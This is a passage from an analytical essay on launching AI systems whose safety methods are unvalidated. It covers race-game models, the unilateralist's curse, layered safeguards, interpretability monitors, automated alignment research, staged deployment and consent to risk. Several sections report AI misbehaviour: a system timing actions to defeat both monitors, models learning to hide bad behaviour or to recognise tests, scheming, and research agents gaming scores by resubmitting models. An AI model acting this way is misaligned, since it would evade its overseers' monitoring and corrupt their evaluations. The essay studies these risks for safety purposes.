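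The result depends on the guesses. With these figures, waiting is better only if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in three. At 20%, launching would be slightly better, with a 44% risk against about 46% for waiting. The table ignores the developer's option to keep waiting after the first year if the rival still hasn't launched, which can only make waiting more attractive.

The comparison also assumes that the developer's system could stop the rival. If it could not, the developer would only add its own risk to the rival's. In the example, the overall risk would be 65%, compared with 50% if the developer had done nothing. Yudkowsky has argued that any system weak enough to be harmless is also too weak to prevent others from building a dangerous one. If so, a developer that wants to stop a rival must rely on its safety method at the level of capability where the method is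 hardest to validate.

### How much confidence people ask for

Some people who reject the least-bad-option argument would still accept a system without proof that it is safe. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could do something powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous ones. He did not require it to agree perfectly with human values. But he thought researchers were not on course to meet even this standard. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

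On that view, p and q are both close to 100%, so a developer gains almost nothing by launching before a rival. But Yudkowsky also thought that restraint by the leading companies would only buy time unless progress in computers and algorithms stopped worldwide, because weaker groups would otherwise eventually be able to build the same thing.

Orthogonal, the group developing QACI, also expects most futures to end badly, but it draws a different conclusion. It favours political coordination but doubts that this can gain more than a few years. If every other project is almost certain to kill everyone, a method with a one in ten chance of success may be the best available. Orthogonal has used this reasoning to choose its research and has no system to launch.

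The same pessimism can support waiting, though. Suppose q is 99%, p is 90%, and there is a 20% chance of a delay long enough to bring p down to 50%. The risk from waiting is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%, which is slightly lower than the 90% risk from launching now. Orthogonal's case therefore depends heavily on its view that little useful delay is possible.

Geoffrey Irving, the scientific head of Resolution, thinks the leading companies' plans have a better chance. In an August 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he described those plans as training models to have a good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring the results closely. He said this "could work", but that there is no strong argument that it will.

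Irving's main worry is that all the evidence comes from systems that are not yet superhuman. He recalled a model at Google DeepMind that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. He expects models to generalise better as they improve, but does not think people should rely on this as much as they do. A developer who takes this worry seriously should have little confidence in its own estimate of p, and still less in a claim that p is below q.

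Asked when AI companies should slow down, Irving answered "Now" and said a careful analysis would probably put the right date in the past. He thinks it is hard for one company to slow down alone, but that fewer than ten people, such as the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, would have to agree to a joint slowdown. A company that slowed down alone might bring that agreement closer. He noted that company heads want only joint action, which he called a convenient argument, though not an empty one.

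A slowdown could also make safer methods practical. Irving expects that the training methods that work may be slower or more expensive, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and a company in an all-out race could not use them. He thinks the economic cost of slowing down would be tolerable, because people have barely begun to use existing models and could keep finding uses for them for ten years.

### Why competitors cut corners

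Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how developers who all want a safe outcome can end up taking large risks. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI is safe with probability s.

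A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also raises its risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

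se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. When there are two teams and both μ and e are 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50%, so half of all races end in disaster. The next table gives the chance of disaster in other cases with μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
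|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so do more teams. Knowing how capable each team is can also be harmful, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects, and steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions gives little advantage. The last could be difficult for formal methods. If validation takes years, a team that skips it gains a large head start, which corresponds to a small μ.

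In the model, each team knows exactly how safe its own system is, which leaves out an important part of the problem. A team with an unvalidated method might aim for a 30% risk and actually take a 60% risk.

### When restraint is in a competitor's own interest

Competitors do not always have a reason to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each of two players develops AI either safely or unsafely throughout. Two safe players earn 59 each. An unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe one, who earns 5.4, and two unsafe players earn 68 each. With probability d, an unsafe player's development ends in disaster and that player earns nothing.

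A player facing a safe opponent should also be safe if 59 is at least (1 − d) × 121.6, that is, when d is at least 51.5%. Against an unsafe opponent, a player should be safe only if 5.4 is at least (1 − d) × 68, that is, when d is at least 92.1%. When d is between these two values, mutual safety and mutual risk-taking are both stable, meaning neither player gains by changing course alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

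In this game a disaster hurts only the player who took the risk. If it killed both, as in the situation the least-bad-option argument describes, being safe alone would be less attractive, because the cautious player would still be exposed to the other's risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine a game in which disaster does strike both sides. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state gets superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of losing control of it. A pause means slower development with no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing control costs C. When the states are equally capable, their formulas give these thresholds:

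| Situation | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the benefit | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but who wins is harder to predict | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first case, both states can safely agree to pause if losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C > 1.6). But until C reaches 8.9, each has to trust the other to pause, because racing is still the better response to a rival that races. Someone who thinks losing control means human extinction would probably set C much higher than 8.9 and would pause whatever the rival did.

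The game also has a case resembling a careful leader's choice, in which one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both race, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. If both race, the risk of losing control is 15%. If the leader pauses while the other state races, that risk falls to about 6%, but the other state's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader does better to pause even though its rival will not.

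Roussel and colleagues make two assumptions that may make restraint look more attractive than it is. They assume that racing is equally dangerous for both states, which leaves out a developer who believes its hurried system is safer than its rival's. They also assume that a pause removes all risk, although a year spent validating a method might leave much of it. They list other simplifications themselves, such as having only two players who each choose once. They argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, but their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and summits from 2023 and 2024.

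Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can support. Above it, the companies risk a disaster that ends both their profits. If both race, each company's profits grow at a rate γ, and if both keep pace with safety they grow at gγ. Pacing can therefore be better for both only if the effective yearly risk from racing is at least

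(1 − g) × γ

If racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed, pacing development to match it lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points. That is worthwhile for the companies only if racing carries an effective risk above 10% a year. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. These companies count only their own lost profits, so a company that also cared about everyone else would accept pacing at lower risks.

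Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let companies punish a competitor that stops pacing. So sharing information is more likely to help if the companies have some agreement to enforce.

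### The unilateralist's curse

A launch can happen by mistake even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that can each take some action alone and that judge its value independently. If the action is harmful and each of N groups has a probability m of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is

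1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

If five groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a launch safe, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty groups it is about 88%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and its estimate of safety is usually too high. These figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. If the groups all relied on the same theorem, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 10%.

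Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits earlier but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse weakens the least-bad-option argument because that argument relies on the developer's own estimate that p is lower than q. If four other groups have examined similar evidence and decided not to launch, the developer should suspect that its estimate of p is too low. In the invented example, the case for hurrying disappears if p is really 50% instead of 30%, because the developer's system is then no safer than the rival's.

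Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share evidence, or ask what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the highest. In one of their models, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but a member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Groups can also agree to follow a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a 1975 conference settled on safety guidelines.

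The unilateralist's curse also applies to agreements, since any one party can break one or refuse to join. If ten people had to agree to a slowdown and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one wrongly refused.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances began with people whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them probably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that excessive deference to authority may once have balanced the curse. A stronger reply in the case of launching a superintelligence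 is that humanity survived the mistakes in that record, so they are a poor guide to acts that leave no chance of recovery.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that groups avoid much of the unilateralist's curse if they allow for their own fallibility. That is encouraging only if developers do so, and commercial and national competition gives them reasons not to.

### Whether belief in a race helps to create one

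The least-bad-option argument usually treats the rival's launch as fixed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that believing a rival is racing can help start a race. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the race narrative almost entirely to American sources, many of them in the technology industry. But if American officials and companies keep insisting there is a race, China may feel it has to join.

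In the example, this would reduce the chance that the rival holds back. If a developer's talk of a race lowered that chance from 50% to 20%, launching would become better than waiting. The developer would then be right to launch, but partly because of what it had said. Orthogonal similarly fears that warnings about AI's dangers might make governments notice how powerful AI is and enter the race.

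The usual reply is that competition is real whatever people say about it, and that a lead can be good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential 2024 essay series on AI and national security, argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes China would neither catch up nor attack to prevent an American monopoly, and that the American government would choose to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

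In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan that tries to satisfy both sides. He wants companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, which in our terms means that waiting could lower p considerably. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate, and that governments eventually seek a global agreement. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restricting its access to advanced chips.

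The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support, and Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort. The American and Chinese governments both reacted badly. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing down because the United States could not afford to lose its lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. These reactions support both sides of the argument, because neither government was ready to hold back, but China was objecting to a plan that explicitly aimed to keep it behind.

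A developer can learn something about whether a rival would wait by offering to wait if the rival does, with inspectors to check that both keep their word. If the rival accepts, its launch was not inevitable. If it refuses, the developer has lost little and can estimate the risk of waiting more accurately. Critics of AI companies argue that a developer that launches because others would do worse should say so openly, state the risk it is taking, and support a general halt. Keeping quiet about the danger makes the rival less likely to agree to wait.

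## Can an unvalidated method be used without relying on it?

A developer can use an unvalidated method without relying on it if the developer already judges its other safeguards sufficient and would deploy the system anyway. A developer that would not deploy the system without the method is relying on it. Suppose a company accepts a risk of at most 1% and its existing safeguards leave a risk of 2%. If it launches because it expects a new formal method to halve that risk, it is relying on the method, however many other safeguards it has.

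Relying on a safety method requires much more confidence than adding it as an extra layer. Where failure would be catastrophic, a developer may need to be 99.9% sure of a method before relying on it. An extra layer only has to prevent enough harm to justify its expense and any harm it causes. Suppose the existing safeguards leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a new method has a 10% chance of being sound, in which case it would prevent the catastrophe. Adding it would lower the risk to 0.9%, which could justify a large expense even though the method would probably fail if used alone.

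Some formal methods are easier than others to use without relying on them. A company can add a gatekeeper that only blocks actions to its other safeguards. It can't add QACI in the same way, because QACI supplies the AI's goal, and without that goal the company would have a different system. Debate changes a model's training, so a company that added it would have to test its other safeguards again on the retrained model.

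### When safeguards fail together

The benefit of a second safeguard depends on how often it fails in the cases where the first one does:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If they fail for exactly the same reasons, both fail 10% of the time and the second adds nothing.

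| How often the second fails when the first has failed | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (same causes) | 10% |

Adding more safeguards does not protect against a cause that makes them all fail. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and in 2% of all cases something defeats every safeguard at once. If the other failures are independent, two safeguards fail together about 2.7% of the time, three about 2.1%, and a hundred still about 2%.

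In the warehouse, a second program that checks each zone would fail along with the first if both read the same late sensor data. A bumper that cuts the power on contact does not use the wireless network, so congestion would not disable it.

If an AI works against its safeguards, its two monitors are more likely to fail together, because the AI could wait for a situation that defeats both. Failure rates from ordinary use would then understate the danger.

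*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy, which has two lines of defence. The first tries to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The second treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does, so it does not assume that the training worked. For safeguards against human misuse, Shah and colleagues also suggest having different people build and attack the safeguards, since a single team may have shared blind spots. They warn that a model trained on its monitor's alarms might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, so the training would have made the monitoring less effective.

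### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, uses its unvalidated tools in this limited way. For years its main aim was a full account of the mechanisms in a network, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, as Smith and others wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

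*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, so the description has to carry much of the information in the snapshot. But training does not directly reward descriptions that are true in their ordinary meaning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

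This method is a good candidate for an extra safeguard because it can catch what an older one misses. Developers already monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but that doesn't show thoughts a model leaves unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the older safeguard is probably getting weaker. The new method may share weaknesses with the model it monitors, since both of its translators begin as copies of that model.

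In a post that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". By the same reasoning, an alarm from an unvalidated method can justify stopping a launch, but the absence of one should not justify going ahead. A company could likewise let an unvalidated gatekeeper block actions without letting it excuse any action from the usual checks. The main drawback would be false alarms.

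### How an extra layer can make things worse

A company that adds an unvalidated safety method may relax its other safeguards. Suppose those safeguards leave a 1% risk, and the company adds a method with a 50% chance of halving the risk and a 50% chance of doing nothing. The company is confident that the method works, so it shortens its testing, and the risk left by the other safeguards rises to 2%. The overall risk is now 1% if the method works and 2% if it doesn't. The average is 1.5%, which is higher than the 1% the company started with.

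Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a more surprising argument, which applies even to safety measures that work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

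1. AI will certainly have a safety failure, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss an argument that concludes people should not make AI safer. They present it as a puzzle, since the reasoning appears sound but the conclusion is implausible, and ask readers to decide which premise to reject. The argument does not count against sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them does not obviously make them more dangerous over time.

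Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The paper's answer is that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety needs very fine control, whereas almost any use of great power can do damage. AI might also help with safety, but even if its ability to protect kept pace with its ability to harm, chance fluctuations would sometimes put harm ahead. The later this happened, the greater the disaster would be.

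A second group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, look beyond the first failure. They suggest that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a slight one, or that AI's benefits might outweigh even a catastrophe. On learning, Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures that make one climb worse also make every later climb worse. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a single bad fall would end all climbing. They consider relying on AI's benefits a gamble, since a powerful AI could create diseases as well as cure them.

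The third reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, as a safety net would for the climber. They answer that undoing harm is harder than causing it, and that mitigation can delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber avoid falling and give her something to grab if she fell, so they could be worthwhile even though they let her climb higher.

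The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI would fail early, kill 10,000 people and frighten everyone into stopping. Suppose also that with the measure, it would either never fail or fail later and kill all eight billion people. The measure would then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure were below 1 in 800,000.

Much depends on whether an early disaster would make people stop. If they would carry on, the later failure will happen anyway and the measure saves 10,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and people can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI is like this, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent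 later ones. The breaches of July 2026 did not stop companies from training stronger models, but they killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to thousands of deaths.

The argument applies most directly when a company relies on the method to justify a launch, because the company then deploys a more powerful system than it otherwise would. Using the method only as an extra layer does not change which system a company deploys today, but it may affect the next one. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up progress towards more dangerous systems. A company could limit this effect by deciding how capable a system its existing safeguards can handle, and keeping to that limit after it adds the new method.

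### Ten reassuring papers that share one assumption

Individually accurate pieces of evidence can also create false confidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation helps assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a compelling but badly wrong assessment, even if none of the AI systems sabotages the research.

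They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming. The case looks strong if the papers are independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming and each paper is three times as likely to be reassuring if the system is not scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers would then be just as reassuring about a scheming system. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers that use the theory would not lower it, just as a hidden flaw limits what repeated tests can show.

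Some shared causes of failure are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are less obvious, such as AI researchers trained on the same data or human reviewers with the same bias. A group of papers can also depend on each other in ways that comparing them two at a time would not reveal. These dependencies can change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside would fail at the same time.

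Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has such problems, but expect them to be worse in research by AI. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Physicists abandoned their mistaken belief in the aether, a supposed medium for light, because experiments exposed the error. In alignment, deploying a dangerous system might be the experiment that exposes an error.

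A formal method has this problem in its specification and its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues call judging whether a theorem's assumptions describe a real system a fuzzy task, meaning one on which human judgment can go systematically wrong. Ten checked theorems would count as one piece of evidence if they all made the same assumption about how training works. Debate doesn't yet solve this either, because it breaks a claim into deductive steps, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. This criticism comes partly from people who work on debate, including Geoffrey Irving, which gives it weight.

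### What automated researchers can already do

AI systems do much better when success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

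Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This discouraged agents from focusing on a single benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

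Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and because luck inflates the winning automated score, which was the best of about 150.

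In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Across the main experiments, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

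The study does not refute the argument about correlated evidence, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their agents worked on faults that people had already named and learned to measure, but no benchmark exists for a fault that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study supports using automated research to add layers of protection against known faults, but gives little reason to rely on such research to certify a system whose faults may be new.

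### Moving up from low stakes

A company can give a method more responsibility as evidence builds up. With a gatekeeper, the stages might be:

1. The gatekeeper runs beside the system and records what it would have blocked, without affecting anything.
2. It blocks actions, and people still review the ones it lets through.
3. It approves low-stakes actions without review.
4. It approves actions that could do serious harm.

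The company begins to rely on the gatekeeper at the third stage. If the reviewers at the second stage check 3,000 approved actions and find no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that the gatekeeper wrongly approves fewer than one action in 1,000 of that kind. This may be enough for actions that are easy to undo. But if a mistake at the fourth stage would do 1,000 times as much harm, the company would need a failure rate 1,000 times lower to keep the expected harm the same. To show that by review alone, the reviewers would have to check about three million actions and find no mistakes. A proof could show it without that many reviews, provided that its assumptions also hold for the high-stakes actions.

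Staged use assumes that each stage resembles the next. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities do not jump suddenly when developers gradually increase computing power and research effort. If so, developers can test their safeguards and discover false assumptions as abilities grow. Abilities could still grow quickly under this assumption, because AI that does research could compress several stages into a short time. Anthropic plans to try a pause for this reason among others. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it will wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

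Evidence can fail to carry over even when abilities grow smoothly, because a system may become able to recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what it had expected. Still, models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

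Higher stakes can also give a system new options. A gatekeeper's clean record on scheduling and filing is little evidence of how it would handle a system that controls its own security settings, because no action in those earlier tasks could have helped the system escape. Some safeguards, such as reading a system's written reasoning, may also fail because they depend on a weakness that the system later loses. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can currently test alignment techniques reliably only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. The debate safety case covers only low-stakes use, partly because its plan to retrain after mistakes works only if people can survive them.

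A company can check whether its evidence carries over from one stage to the next by predicting, before each move, how often and in what ways the method will fail. If the predictions are wrong, it should go back a stage and find out why. Several accurate predictions in a row would be some evidence that the next will be accurate too. But moving to a system that could resist correction would need separate evidence about whatever changes at that step.

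## Who may accept the risk, and what must developers show before deployment?

A company can decide how much risk to take for itself, but launching a superintelligence would also endanger people who had no say in the decision. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the company to a taxi driver who asks the family in the back whether to try to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and almost any family would refuse.

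Häggström notes three differences between the taxi and the release of a powerful AI model, and thinks each gives the company more reason for restraint. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of catastrophe. Second, the stakes are much larger, because a good model could bring far greater benefits than five minutes saved, and a rogue one could kill eight billion people instead of four. Third, the driver asks permission, while AI companies have asked almost nobody.

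### Consent to a risk that nobody can opt out of

A patient can refuse a treatment after a doctor explains its risks. Häggström accepts that informed consent does not work this way for projects that affect everyone. If every person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped much of the technology that made people richer. Without individual vetoes, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that "informed consent" is then the wrong name, because individuals cannot opt out.

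Häggström asks for collective consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He saw no such elections when he wrote in August 2025. In a later reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks companies need this consent even if their plans succeed, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market.

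The main reply, which draws on Bostrom's case for an early launch, is that people would also die during a delay, and none of them agreed to it. If a developer needs permission to risk lives by launching, a government would seem to need permission to let people die by forbidding a launch.

This shows that waiting doesn't automatically have everyone's consent, but it doesn't show that a company may choose for everyone. A vote could authorise either waiting or launching, and people who are old or ill could vote for a quick launch. Holding the vote would take time. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, or 0.8% of humanity, if a successful launch would have ended all deaths at once. Bostrom's model puts the yearly loss at 2.5%. On either figure, a year spent seeking consent is worthwhile for people alive today if safety research during that year lowers the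 launch risk by three percentage points. A collective decision would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic developer would no longer decide alone.

*If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay on Nicholas Decker's blog, makes a different objection. It points out that people expose others to a risk of death all the time. Drivers may hit pedestrians, and anyone who plays outside may catch a disease and spread it. Imposing a risk therefore can't be wrong in itself, and the argument has to be about how large the risk is.

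Häggström agrees that the size of a risk matters, and would not object to a driving manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. But driving also differs from launching a superintelligence in its rules and in who benefits. Legislatures set speed limits and require licences and insurance, and most pedestrians benefit from roads. A developer working under similar rules would have a better claim to impose a small risk than one that wrote its own.

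The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström gives no figure for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment.

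He also warns against applying the limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half. Keeping the total at 2% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.06%. A developer who accepts a 2% risk from its own unvalidated method would leave no allowance for anyone else's system.

### When the remaining risk is acceptable

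Robots that keep learning after they leave the factory raise the same question on a smaller scale. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that nobody can align such robots perfectly. People disagree about values, their values change, and engineers may not be able to teach a machine all the exceptions. Designers should therefore ask when the residual risk, the risk that remains after every precaution, is acceptable. They propose three conditions:

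- **The risk is limited.** There must be credible limits on the harm. As well as likelihood and severity, designers should consider how many people the robot exposes, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible and whether small risks could add up. Frequent failures may be tolerable if people can contain and repair them.
- **The risk is justified.** Developers must be able to defend it in public, including who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. A robot that endangers only a few people may still be unacceptable if all of them are low-paid workers.
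- **The assessment is open to revision.** Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playgrounds, where hotter summers have made some equipment hot enough to burn children. Designers who had judged the equipment safe need to be able to change their minds.

The warehouse robot could meet all three. Its margin and low speed limit the harm, staff can help set the rules, and engineers can widen the margin when conditions change. An irreversible launch fails the third because people could no longer act on a revised assessment. Van Lier and colleagues recommend introducing robots as a social experiment that proceeds in steps and can be stopped, starting in public places before moving into private homes. This requires that people be able to shut a robot down.

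The first condition may also be too strict for a launch that could kill everyone. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this rules out a launch with even a one in 10³⁰ chance of such harm, and they do not say how small a chance would be negligible. A sound guarantee could put an upper bound on the probability of harm, but it would not settle who should bear the remaining risk.

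The second condition affects what counts as consent. Van Lier and colleagues follow the philosopher Behnam Taebi in separating social acceptance from ethical acceptability, since people may accept a technology because they lack information or realistic alternatives. If voters approve a launch because officials told them a rival would otherwise launch something worse, but the rival would in fact have waited, the vote is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

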